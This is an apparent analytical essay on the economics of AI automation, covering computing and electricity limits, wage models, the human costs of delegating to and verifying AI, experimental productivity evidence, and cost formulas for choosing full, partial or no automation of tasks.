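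Efficiency may be improving faster than OpenAI's figures suggest. The world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, while the electricity used by AI-focused data centres rose by only 50 per cent, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. These figures imply that computing per unit of electricity doubled in a year, although some chips sold in 2025 may not have been running yet. If it kept doubling every year for five years and electricity use tripled over that time, there would be 96 times as much computing power, still far below Epoch AI's trend.

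The method behind the middle estimate gives about 28 million workers for the end of 2025. Growth of 13 to 96 times would raise that to roughly 360 million to 2.7 billion by the end of 2030. The low case would reach only 13 to 96 million, at most a tenth of the world's knowledge workers. Electricity could therefore be a minor delay or a severe limit, depending mostly on how many tokens an hour of work takes. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* also notes that energy demand depends on tokens per unit of useful work, which is poorly measured. Smaller models that match today's best would raise all these figures, and agents that reason longer about each task would lower them.

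### Wages when computing power is scarce

The economist Pascual Restrepo has worked out what happens to wages if AI can do all work but computing power remains scarce. In the model of Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, people and computers can both do any kind of work. The amount done is

X = L + Q / α

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power assigned to that work, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour. If AI can't do the work at all, α is infinite.

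Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work and that total computing power grows without limit. Doubling all labour and computing power doubles output, and competition pays each of them what an extra unit adds to output. Restrepo also divides work into two kinds. The economy can't keep growing unless "bottleneck" work grows too or becomes ever more valuable, whereas it can grow indefinitely with a fixed amount of "supplementary" work. (Elsewhere, a bottleneck task means one that AI can't yet do.)

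AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, at least alongside people, because a fixed number of people would otherwise hold back everything else. If all work is of this kind, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + the computing power that would replace all workers)

where A is the output from one extra unit of computing power. A worker whose labour would take α units to replace frees those units for use elsewhere, where they produce A × α. That product is the worker's wage. In the opening example, AI work costs $37 an hour because chips are scarce. An engineer whose hour takes the same computing power to replace could no longer charge $120, but could still charge $37. With enough chips to bring the price down to $3, both the engineer and the analyst would earn $3 for that work.

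Wages therefore stay above zero, but labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. That share is at most the computing power needed to replace all workers, divided by the sum of that amount and the computing power that exists. For cognitive labour alone, if there are a billion human workers and AI is equivalent to another 90 million, the ceiling is 92 per cent. If AI were equivalent to 10 billion workers, the ceiling would be 9 per cent.

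People may permanently keep some supplementary work that AI could do. Restrepo suggests that this might include design, customer support and judicial work. So many people might be available for it that their wages would be too low to justify using computing power instead. This would leave a good deal of intellectual work with people, but their pay could never exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace them.

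How AI takes over intellectual work depends on whether computing power or capable AI is scarcer. If computing power is scarcer, firms first automate the work that needs the least of it, and wages adjust gradually. If firms have plenty of chips but lack capable systems, they automate each kind of work as soon as AI can do it, and some wages drop suddenly. AI's low cost relative to human labor today, together with its failures that more spending can't fix, suggests that capability is the tighter limit for most office work. Coding may already be closer to being limited by computing power.

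Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, object that Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given. Buyers will stop adding chips once an extra chip earns less than it costs. If AI's cost per task falls slowly, computing power might level off while some work is still too expensive to automate. The slower growth in the IEA's projections would only delay Restrepo's result, so it doesn't show that computing power will level off, but the delay makes the years before that result matter more.

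Scarce electricity also weakens a more hopeful part of the model. Restrepo argues that total wages can't end up below their level before AI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. But they would have to outbid data centres for the electricity and land the zone needs. Restrepo acknowledges this exception but replies that wages plus the income from land and other scarce resources would still rise. Workers who own none of those resources might not gain, however. Thompson and colleagues add that Restrepo's comparison is with a world without any automation, so workers could still lose in the move from today's partial automation to full automation.

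## How does the way people and AI share work change how much is handed over?

Even if computing power were free, handing over a task would still take human time. Someone has to say what they want, supply the background, step in when the AI goes wrong, check the result and correct it. If those steps take longer than doing the work, people have little reason to hand it over.

### Where the time goes

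The market research analyst spends nine hours gathering figures on competitors. Suppose there are 60 figures, each takes nine minutes, and AI would get six of them wrong. The table compares three ways of handing the task to AI, using invented times in minutes.

| Stage | A finished table, no sources | Linked sources and an early pause | The same again next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating what is wanted | 10 | 20 | 10 |
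| Supplying context | 20 | 40 | 5 |
| Letting the system work | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping in | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Checking | 540 | 90 | 90 |
| Correcting | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| **Total** | **570** | **201** | **151** |

In the first case, the analyst sends a short request and gets back a table that doesn't show where the numbers came from, so the analyst has to find each number again to check it. Correcting an error takes no extra time, because the analyst already has the right figure. Handing over the task takes analysts half an hour longer than doing it themselves.

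In the second case, the analyst writes fuller instructions, attaches last year's report and asks for a link to the exact passage behind every figure. The system also stops after the first five, and the analyst notices that it has mixed calendar years with financial years. Correcting this prevents two of the six errors. Checking a figure against its linked passage takes a minute and a half, and fixing each of the four remaining errors takes nine minutes. The analyst now spends less than three and a half hours on the task.

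By the next quarter, the instructions and background are in a file, and preparation takes 15 minutes instead of an hour. Checking then makes up 60 per cent of the remaining time.

The early pause helps because a misunderstanding about years affects every later figure. But if the system stopped after each figure and the analyst took two minutes to respond each time, stepping in would take two hours. The zeros in the table also hold only if the analyst can do something else while the system works. Some software developers told METR (2026) that they work on something else while an agent runs, often an unrelated task.

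### Levels of automation

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels of automation while studying remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 1, the person does everything. At level 5, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time, and at level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person. Levels 5 and 6 are nearly the same while the person is paying attention. But if an analyst is in a meeting and misses a proposal to send figures to a client, a level 5 system waits for approval, while a level 6 system sends them when the time runs out.

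In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens pointed out that a system can have different levels of automation for four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The analyst might let AI collect figures without asking permission and have it suggest which of two conflicting figures to believe, but keep the decision about what to publish.

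A higher level of automation can leave the person less able to do the rest of the job. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) cites an experiment on AI-supported note-taking. Highly automated notes saved effort at the time but reduced how much people later understood and remembered, while intermediate help could keep them more engaged. An analyst who has to answer a client's questions about a report may therefore want to write some of it even if AI could write it all.

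Describing how people use language models also requires separating how much of a task they hand over from how much they let the system decide. The ten levels blur this distinction, which Anthropic (2026) draws in its January 2026 Economic Index report. Someone who asks for a French translation of a paragraph hands over the whole task but leaves the system few decisions. Someone who asks why a competitor's sales fell also lets the system choose where to look and when to stop, so they have much more to check.

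People haven't moved steadily up the levels as models have improved. Between August and November 2025, the share of conversations in Anthropic's Claude app in which users gave an instruction and left the model to complete the task fell from 39 to 32 per cent. The largest increase was in conversations where people worked through a task with the model step by step. Anthropic suggests that new features such as memory and file creation encouraged this. By contrast, businesses that connect their own software to Claude used about three quarters of their requests to automate a task.

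### The cost of supplying context

Gwern Branwen argues in *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard* that people delegate little even to capable human assistants, because giving them the context and rearranging the work around them takes so much effort. Some companies that supply remote assistants make clients take a short course on how to use one. Branwen suggests that people who can't find a use for AI ask whether they could give the task to a person who worked for free. If they couldn't, the difference between artificial and human intelligence can't be the reason.

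Branwen's example is a short essay arguing that cats bite during petting because it sets off their prey drive. It took an hour or two to write, and Branwen valued it at about $100. Feedback from several models was worth less than 5 per cent of that. The models seemed to have the relevant facts about cats, but they lacked Branwen's collection of clippings and couldn't match the style or insert the text in the right place on the website. Branwen would happily pay $100 each time a single sentence produced a draft ready to edit, and has perhaps ten such ideas a month, but was spending only about $50 a month on AI.

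The models in this example are long out of date, and current agents can search a folder of clippings and edit a website's files. That makes context much easier to supply, as long as someone has written it down.

The test is also less decisive than Branwen suggests. Even a free human assistant would take hours to reply and would tire of trivial requests. AI can answer in seconds and read a thousand pages first, so it can be worth using for a two-minute question that nobody would bother emailing to an assistant. If a task fails the test, the obstacle is something other than intelligence, but AI may still be able to overcome it.

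Giving an AI the context it needs is largely a one-time effort, which favours handing over work that recurs. Suppose Branwen spent 100 hours building a system that saved an hour and a half per essay. It would take 67 essays to recover that time, or about seven months at ten essays a month. Someone who writes one essay a month would need more than five years. This is one reason two people with the same job and the same model can reasonably hand over very different amounts of work.

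The system also has to give people enough context to understand what it tells them. Wang and colleagues studied more than 84,000 conversations that Americans had with ChatGPT and Gemini about money or health in 2025. They counted how often users repeated a request or asked for clarification after a misunderstanding. These breakdowns were more common when people wanted research, comparisons or personal analysis than when they wanted a simple fact. They were also common when people were trying to learn, although learners hand over little of the decision.

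Shorter answers didn't always help. Among short answers, those with a more varied vocabulary had fewer repeated requests, but this advantage shrank as answers got longer. These are correlations, and a user may repeat a request for other reasons, such as thinking of a better way to phrase it. Still, they suggest that telling an AI to "keep it brief" is too crude a way to save the reader's time.

### Single requests and conversations

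Anthropic's report also gives evidence on what people achieve by stepping in. It covers a million conversations in the Claude app and a million requests from businesses' software, from one week in November 2025. Claude judged whether each attempt succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed to do the same work.

For the business requests, the success rate fell from about 60 per cent on tasks of less than an hour to about 45 per cent on tasks of five hours or more. The fitted line crosses 50 per cent at 3.5 hours. In the app, success fell much more slowly with length, and the line, if extended, reaches 50 per cent at about 19 hours. Anthropic attributes the difference to the way a conversation breaks a long task into steps and lets the user correct the course after each one.

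That is plausible, but comparing 3.5 hours with 19 doesn't measure how much conversation helps, because the two groups brought different tasks. Businesses chose tasks that suited automation, about half of them in computing and mathematics, while app users chose tasks that might benefit from discussion. People in both groups probably avoided tasks they expected the AI to fail at. The business data also consist of single requests and replies, some taken from the middle of a longer session, so a failed request may have led to success on the next one. A fairer test would assign the same tasks at random to single requests and to conversations.

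For the same reasons, neither figure can be compared with METR's time horizons, which are measured by giving every model the same tasks. The data also predate Claude Opus 4.5, so the levels are out of date. Claude may have missed failures that an expert would notice, or that became visible only when the user tried to use the result.

Counting AI's failures substantially lowers estimates of its economic value. Anthropic had estimated that its models, as they were then being used, could add 1.8 percentage points to annual US labour productivity growth for a decade. When it accounted for how often the models succeeded, the estimate fell to 1.2 points using the app data and 1.0 using the business data.

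Even this adjustment may be too small. Anthropic takes the logarithm of the speed-up on each task and multiplies it by the success rate. The average app conversation covers work that would take a person 3.1 hours alone and takes 15 minutes with Claude, which is a speed-up of 12.4 times. At the average success rate of 67 per cent, the adjusted speed-up is

12.4^0.67 ≈ 5.4

But suppose each failure wastes the 15 minutes and the person then does all the work by hand. The average time is 0.25 + 0.33 × 3.1 ≈ 1.27 hours, and the speed-up is only 2.4 times. Anthropic's method makes more sense if a task has many parts and people use AI only for the parts it does well. The right adjustment therefore depends on how early people can tell that an attempt is failing, which depends partly on design.

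### What experiments have found

In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments that compared a person and an AI working together with each working alone. On average, the pairs did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations, although they usually did better than the person alone. Pairs tended to fall short of the better partner on decisions, such as whether an image was fake, and did relatively better at creating content. They also tended to beat the better partner when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI.

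A person who is less accurate than the AI but has the final say must know when to overrule it, because overruling it at the wrong times makes the result worse.

The meta-analysis is now mainly of historical interest. Margondai and colleagues note that most of the experiments came before today's leading language models and that many used simple systems that only sorted cases into categories. The results also varied greatly, and nearly 98 per cent of that variation came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular arrangement.

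In a trial in early 2025, METR paid 16 experienced open-source developers to work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards the developers still thought it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

METR has since run two further experiments.

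| Experiment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | With and without AI | Tasks took 19% longer (95% interval: 2% to 39% longer) |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | With and without AI | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | With and without AI | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
| November 2026 pilot | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6, each with a person | 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 |

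The late 2025 results probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

A few such omissions can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10 per cent, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI halves the total, from 40 hours to 20. If the developer leaves out the long task, the experiment will show a saving of only 10 per cent. METR thinks only a minority of tasks and developers were missing, which limits the bias, but these may be the ones AI helps most. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer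 models do speed developers up and that this type of trial has become unreliable.

The latest pilot avoids the problem by letting everyone use AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This shows that a better model can save people a good deal of time on a task where success is measured by running time. It doesn't show how much time either model saves compared with no AI, or whether the gain would be as large for a report that someone has to judge.

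A randomised trial of 4,867 developers at several companies, summarised in *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), helps to explain why the 2025 developers slowed down. AI tools raised productivity by 26 per cent on average, but most of the gain went to junior developers, and senior ones who knew their code gained little or nothing. An expert in a familiar project already has the context, so explaining it to AI may take longer than making the change by hand.

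Practice with AI also matters. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. When developers started using AI, the number of code changes they submitted rose by about 12 per cent. As they used it more, the number reached about 1.5 times the earlier level. A short experiment could easily miss most of that growth. However, the company didn't assign AI at random, so productive developers may have used it more.

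The gain also depended on the age of the project. Starting to use AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. METR's developers worked on mature projects, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

Surveys give higher figures. In May 2026, METR reported that 349 technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2. METR doubts that the effect is so large. Besides misjudging their speed, people may choose different tasks once they have AI. An analyst might use it to make 20 extra charts in an hour that would have taken days to draw by hand, but the client may have wanted only one.

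### The cost of verifying

As AI does more of the work, people spend more of their time checking it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this shift using two costs. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on people's time and experience and on how long mistakes take to show up. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to verify therefore widens.

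The two costs divide work into four zones. The examples below apply them to the analyst's job.

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe industrial zone": percentages calculated from survey data | "Runaway risk zone": a five-year sales forecast |
| **Hard to automate** | "Human artisan zone": getting the client to sign off on a research question | "Pure tacit zone": sensing that a client is losing confidence |

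This would explain why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first, since people can judge the results in seconds. It also predicts that the cost of verifying limits how much useful work AI does, but may not limit how much work people hand over. A firm that skips the checks saves money now, and its customers or the public may bear much of the loss from the errors. Competition then pushes firms to use AI in the runaway risk zone as well. The measured amount of work would rise faster than its real value.

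Catalini and colleagues also expect good checkers to become scarcer. Junior staff learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work, so fewer of them become experts if AI does it instead. Senior staff turn their knowledge into data that helps train their replacements.

Evidence for a loss of skill is limited so far. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of experienced doctors who look for growths in the colon. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, their detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. But the study had only 19 doctors, and the patients examined before and after the change differed in ways that affect the rate.

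A bigger weakness of the model is that the effort of verifying depends heavily on how AI presents its work. In the analyst's example, links cut the time needed to check a figure from nine minutes to one and a half, with no change in human ability. Presentation can also affect how accurately people check. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Friedman and colleagues in which people were better at spotting faulty AI reasoning when the explanation was medium-length than when it was shorter or longer. Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in better checking tools but still expect verification to fall behind.

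People don't verify every piece of human work either. A manager usually trusts an analyst with a good record and checks a few figures. With AI, sampling is a good way to detect a bad batch but a poor way to correct it. If an analyst checks 20 of an AI's 60 figures at random and 6 of the 60 are wrong, the analyst has only an 8 per cent chance of seeing no errors. But on average, four of the six errors will be in the unchecked figures, so the analyst has to check the rest after finding even one error.

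People could check an AI system's work more easily if it flagged uncertain figures. Margondai and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which language models mostly rated their confidence between 80 and 100 per cent, whether or not their answers were right. Newer models may give more accurate ratings, but if they don't, the ratings are little help in deciding which figures to check.

### Can AI check AI?

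The most direct objection to Catalini and colleagues is that AI can also do the verifying, so the cost of verification would fall along with the cost of everything else. They answer that this produces false confidence, because the system that checks the work tends to have the same blind spots as the one that did it.

How much a second system helps by checking an AI's work depends on how many errors the two share. Suppose the AI makes 10 errors in 100 figures and the second system catches 80 per cent of them, leaving 2. If 5 of the 10 errors instead come from a misunderstanding that both systems share, the second system misses those 5 and catches 4 of the other 5, leaving 6. A third system with the same misunderstanding would reduce the number only to about 5, whereas a person who independently noticed half of the remaining errors would reduce it to 3.

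At the company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of completed code changes per engineer within a year. Submitted changes grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent, and the typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment.

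The proportion of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and fixes soon after release stayed flat. This is evidence for letting AI check AI's work, at least for code, where automatic tests catch many mistakes. But He and colleagues warn that these measures of quality miss outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The company may also have used AI mainly for safer changes.

Broader data are less reassuring. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports figures from Faros AI, an analytics company, on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams up to May 2026. Individual developers kept their gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster. Bugs per developer may have risen because each developer produced more code. That can't explain the rise in incidents per change, but larger changes might.

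Human review also slows the work down. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), which uses data on 718 firms, found that coding agents raised code output by 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the measure. Reviews then took longer and led to more comments, and more changes needed revision. The firms' output of finished software didn't rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes another study, in which coding activity rose by up to 180 per cent but software releases rose by only 30 per cent. Checking is one of several human steps that can cause this gap.

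But human reviewers are a low standard for AI to meet. Margondai and colleagues conclude that teams of people and AI fail mainly by accepting AI output automatically. They cite a survey of 319 office workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically about its answers. A reviewer who has twice the usual load and approves changes without comment may catch little that an AI reviewer would miss. If so, the firm loses less by removing that person than the fall in human review suggests.

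Human checking is most useful where the systems are likely to make the same mistake. The analyst could have a second model compare all 60 figures with their linked passages and flag, say, ten doubtful ones. Checking those and ten others chosen at random would take 30 minutes instead of 90, cutting the quarterly task from 151 minutes to 91. But both models would accept a figure that matches its source even if the source is wrong, so the analyst might spend part of the hour saved checking whether the sources are reliable.

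## When is it worth automating all of a task, part of it or none?

A firm can combine the price of running AI, the cost of checking it and its success rate into one comparison. Let W be a person's pay for a task, a the inference cost, v the checking cost and p the success rate. Suppose that a person checks every result and does the task again from scratch if the result isn't usable. The expected cost with AI is

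a + v + (1 − p)W

Without AI the firm pays W, so AI saves

pW − a − v

and is worth using when pW is greater than a + v.

For a task with W = $100, a = $3, v = $20 and p = 0.65, the expected cost with AI is 3 + 20 + 35 = $58, which saves $42. Halving the inference cost raises the saving to only $43.50. Halving the checking cost raises it to $52, and a success rate of 80 per cent raises it to $57. These effects depend on the starting values. If inference cost $40 per task instead of $3, halving it would raise the saving from $5 to $25.

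The break-even success rate is (a + v)/W, or 23 per cent in this example, so AI can be worth trying even if it fails most of the time.

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to 220 tasks in OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. An expert cost $361 per task on average and a review of the AI's output cost $86, so trying the AI first saved money only if it succeeded more than about 24 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's output beat the expert's only 12.5 per cent of the time, and trying it first would have raised the cost by about 11 per cent. GPT-5 won 39 per cent of the time, which cut the cost by about $54 per task, or 15 per cent. Both models are now old, but the figures show how little the AI's low price can matter. A GPT-5 run cost less than a dollar, yet the saving was small because people still had to review everything and redo most of it.

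The calculation probably underrates GPT-5, because it counts a result as a success only if experts preferred it to the human version. When other experts rated the results that had lost, they most often judged them "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29 per cent of ratings were worse than that. A firm that redid only the results with those worse ratings would redo at most 18 per cent of the tasks and pay about $151 per task instead of $307. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the cost of reviewing the expert's own work, which many firms review too.

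### Repairing, retrying and choosing

People often don't have to start again when AI fails. If repairing a bad result costs a fraction c of doing the task by hand, the expected cost becomes

a + v + (1 − p)cW

If c is one half, the saving in the first example rises from $42 to $59.50, slightly more than an 80 per cent success rate would save without repairs. The simplest argument for partial automation is that checking and repairing an AI draft can cost less than writing one. In this example, AI would save $27 per task even if every draft needed repair.

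When the AI fails, a firm can have it try again. If every attempt has the same chance of success, a second attempt is worth making whenever the first was, and a firm that keeps trying until the AI succeeds pays (a + v)/p on average, or about $35 in the example. But if the AI can never do the tasks it failed, a second attempt at them cuts the $42 saving to $34. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that unlimited retries with GPT-5 would have made the work 1.63 times cheaper than using an expert alone. Unlimited retries with GPT-4o would have almost doubled the cost, since someone has to review each failure.

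Knowing which tasks the AI does well can be worth more than any of these improvements. Suppose the AI always succeeds at 65 tasks out of 100, and the firm has learned which 65. The firm can give those to the AI without checking the results and give the rest to people. The average saving is then $63 per task, with the same AI at the same price.

Partial automation can also divide the work by case, instead of having a person and an AI share each one. Research by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, found that the best policy lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and leaves the uncertain ones to people. Under this policy, showing people the AI's predictions adds little, partly because people make less effort when they see a confident prediction.

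### What the formula leaves out

W should be the cost of the best alternative, which may be a person who already uses AI. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM 5.2, an open model, with experts working with and without AI on the 220 GDPval tasks. Experts with AI took about 23 per cent less time, and GLM 5.2 matched their work about half as often as it matched the work of experts without AI. If the same happened in the first example, W would fall to $77 and p to 0.325, reducing the saving from $42 to $2.

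Zeinali and colleagues subtract the cost of running GLM 5.2, about $1.92 per task, from the value of its successful work. The gain is about $72 per task compared with unassisted experts and about $22 compared with assisted ones. They don't include the cost of having a person check the output, so a review costing more than $22 would wipe out the gain over an assisted expert. The $86 review in the original GDPval study would exceed even the larger gain, although the two studies measure time and weight tasks differently. Graders in that study also had to compare two pieces of work, which probably takes longer than deciding whether one is usable.

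The same data show why a firm needs to compare costs for each kind of task. GLM 5.2 succeeded at 55 per cent of sales tasks but only 40 per cent of tasks for factory supervisors, such as planning a schedule to clear a backlog. A successful sales task replaced work worth about $45, and a successful supervisor's task replaced work worth about $310. If a review cost $30 in both cases, a firm using AI would lose about $7 on the average sales task and gain about $92 on the average supervisor's task. There were only five supervisor's tasks, so the exact gain is unreliable, but AI can save a firm more on expensive work even if it succeeds less often.

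The formula also assumes that the person checking finds every failure. If an extra share e of results contains an error that nobody notices, and each such error costs L, the saving becomes

pW − a − v − eL

where "extra" means beyond the errors that people would have made and missed themselves. Suppose e is 2 per cent. If an error costs $100, perhaps because someone has to apologise and send a corrected table, the saving falls from $42 to $40. At $2,000 per error it falls to $2. If an error makes a client choose the wrong market and costs $10,000, using AI loses $158 per task.

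Cheaper checking is therefore less attractive if it is also less thorough. Halving the checking cost in the example saves $10 per task. If that lets through one more error in every hundred tasks, it is worth doing only when an error costs less than $1,000.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated about 3 per cent of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. That is at most 1.8 per cent of all its results. If nobody caught these mistakes, an average loss of about $3,000 each would cancel the $54 saving per task. If reviewers caught nine out of ten, each one they missed would have to cost about $30,000 on average to cancel it.

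Faster or better work can justify AI even when it saves no labour. If getting a report on Monday instead of Thursday is worth another $30 to the client, the firm can add $30 to the saving each time the AI succeeds. Set-up costs make AI harder to justify. A firm that spends $4,200 on instructions, software connections and training, and saves $42 per task, recovers the money after 100 tasks. Setting up a specialised AI system can cost hundreds of times as much.

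### Fixed costs and the corner bakery

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied computer vision systems, which interpret images, and considered only those that would replace people on a whole task. They identified 414 tasks in US businesses that such a system might do, asked people who knew the work how accurate the system would have to be, and estimated the cost of adapting an existing model to each task.

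The corner bakery example comes from this study. The bakery's five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6 per cent of their effort checking ingredients, so a system that did this would save about $14,000 a year. The main cost estimate is $1.765 million to build and deploy a system and about $243,000 a year to maintain it. Over five years, with future costs and savings discounted at 5 per cent a year, a firm would need about 220 bakers to recover the engineering cost alone. With the cheapest set-up that Svanberg and colleagues consider, which has a small engineering team and free data and computing, it would need about 55.

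Across the economy, the vision tasks worth automating accounted for only 23 per cent of the pay that went to all vision tasks. Changing one cost assumption at a time raised this estimate to 33 per cent at most, and assuming that a system was twice as valuable as the worker it replaced raised it to 30 per cent. With the cheapest set-up, the estimate was 49 per cent. Many vision tasks take up a small part of a job in a small firm, so some wouldn't be worth automating even if the system cost only $1,000.

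Sharing systems made a much larger difference. If a single system did each task for the whole country, automation would be worthwhile for 88 per cent of the pay. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* points out that this figure depends on providers keeping prices competitive, but high development costs could leave an industry with only one provider. Svanberg and colleagues expected sharing to spread slowly, because sellers have to persuade many separate firms and much of the data needed to adapt a system is private.

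### Why the last few per cent can cost so much

Li and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, extended this work in 2026 with a model in which each firm chooses how much of a task to automate. The model compares the human time saved by a more accurate system with the cost of making it more accurate.

They measure the time saved using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a worker has to choose among n equally likely answers, the entropy is ln n. An inspector looking for one of eight equally likely faults starts with ln 8, or about 2.08. Suppose an AI system narrows the eight faults to two. The remaining uncertainty is ln 2, or about 0.69. The share of human time saved is

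(uncertainty at the start − uncertainty after AI) / (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty the job allows)

up to a maximum of 1. If the job allows no uncertainty, the system saves the inspector two thirds of the time. Most jobs allow some, because workers make mistakes too. Full automation therefore requires the AI only to match a typical worker.

This rule has some support from psychology experiments in the 1950s, in which people's reaction times rose linearly with the entropy of the choice. But choosing a button in a laboratory is very different from judging a report, and the rule assumes that people continue from where the AI stopped. An inspector who doesn't trust the system will look for all eight faults anyway. The model doesn't count checking as separate work, so it probably overstates the savings from partial automation when people have to verify what the AI has done.

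To estimate the cost of accuracy, Li and colleagues trained an image model in 80 configurations, varying the amount of data, the size of the model and the number of possible answers. They estimate that a small system saves 80 per cent of human time on a task with two possible answers, while a system with four times the data and a hundred times the training computation saves 91 per cent. With 500 possible answers, the same increase raises the saving from 35 to 75 per cent. The increase therefore helps much less when the small system is already good.

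An invented cost curve shows how this can make partial automation the cheapest choice. Let r be the share of human time that AI saves, and suppose that the system costs

10 + 2 / (1.02 − r)

thousand dollars a year. Automating half the work costs about $14,000, nine tenths about $27,000 and all of it $110,000. If people doing all the work would cost W thousand dollars a year, the total cost is (1 − r)W plus the cost of the system. It is lowest where 1.02 − r equals the square root of 2/W, unless that would make r greater than 1 or the total greater than W.

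| Yearly cost if people do all the work | Cheapest share for AI | Total yearly cost at that share | Total yearly cost if AI does everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | None | $10,000 | $110,000 |
| $100,000 | 88% | $36,000 | $110,000 |
| $1 million | 98% | $79,000 | $110,000 |
| $10 million | All | $110,000 | $110,000 |

The task and the technology are the same in every row. In the second row, full automation would cost more than using no AI, but partial automation cuts the cost by almost two thirds. In the last row, there is so much work that even the final, most expensive improvement saves more than it costs.

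### Eleven per cent or twenty-three?

To apply the model to real jobs, Li and colleagues surveyed 3,778 people familiar with the work and used their answers for 420 vision tasks. The survey asked how often workers normally make mistakes and how often they would if they had to guess blindfolded. GPT-4o estimated how many separate judgements each task involves and how many possible answers each judgement has, and five researchers reviewed its estimates.

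If every firm has to build its own vision systems, automation is worthwhile for 10.8 per cent of the work these systems could do, measured by pay. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99 per cent of firms would automate nothing, but the few that would automate are large and employ many of the workers.

This is less than half of the 23 per cent in the 2024 study, even though firms can now also choose to automate only part of a task. That option can't explain much of the drop. It may lead some firms to leave a little work to people instead of automating everything, but it also allows some automation at firms that would otherwise have had none.

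The later study assumes higher costs, which probably explains most of the difference. Li and colleagues raise engineering costs by about a fifth for wage growth, to $2.14 million at the start and $295,000 a year. They assume a thousand rounds of initial training instead of one, and six rounds of retraining a year instead of one. They also build a separate system for each judgement within a task. Finally, they count only the visual part of each task as a possible saving, which leaves less pay to offset the fixed cost.

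Neither percentage is a good estimate of how much office work is worth giving to AI today. Both studies take their engineering costs from the same IBM project, which built a forecasting system, not a vision system. An analyst who uses a general-purpose model doesn't need a project of that kind.

### Does partial automation last?

Li and colleagues claim that partial automation is often the cheapest long-run arrangement, but their results support this only when each firm builds its own systems. If firms in the same narrow industry share systems, the share of pay worth automating rises from 10.8 to 96.7 per cent. If the whole economy shares them, it reaches 99.6 per cent, and full automation accounts for 95.8 percentage points of that. Partial automation almost disappears because so many users share the cost of the last improvements.

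People and AI would split some tasks for longer than others. With sharing within each industry, AI would take over nearly all the visual work of airport security screeners, who mostly choose among a few answers. Zoologists spend about 13 per cent of their time counting and identifying wildlife, often having to tell apart about 250 species. AI would save them about 6 per cent of their working time, all through partial automation.

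General-purpose language models are already shared on this scale, so a small firm can benefit from an expensive improvement without paying for it separately. Thompson now acknowledges that this sharing lowers the fixed-cost barrier.

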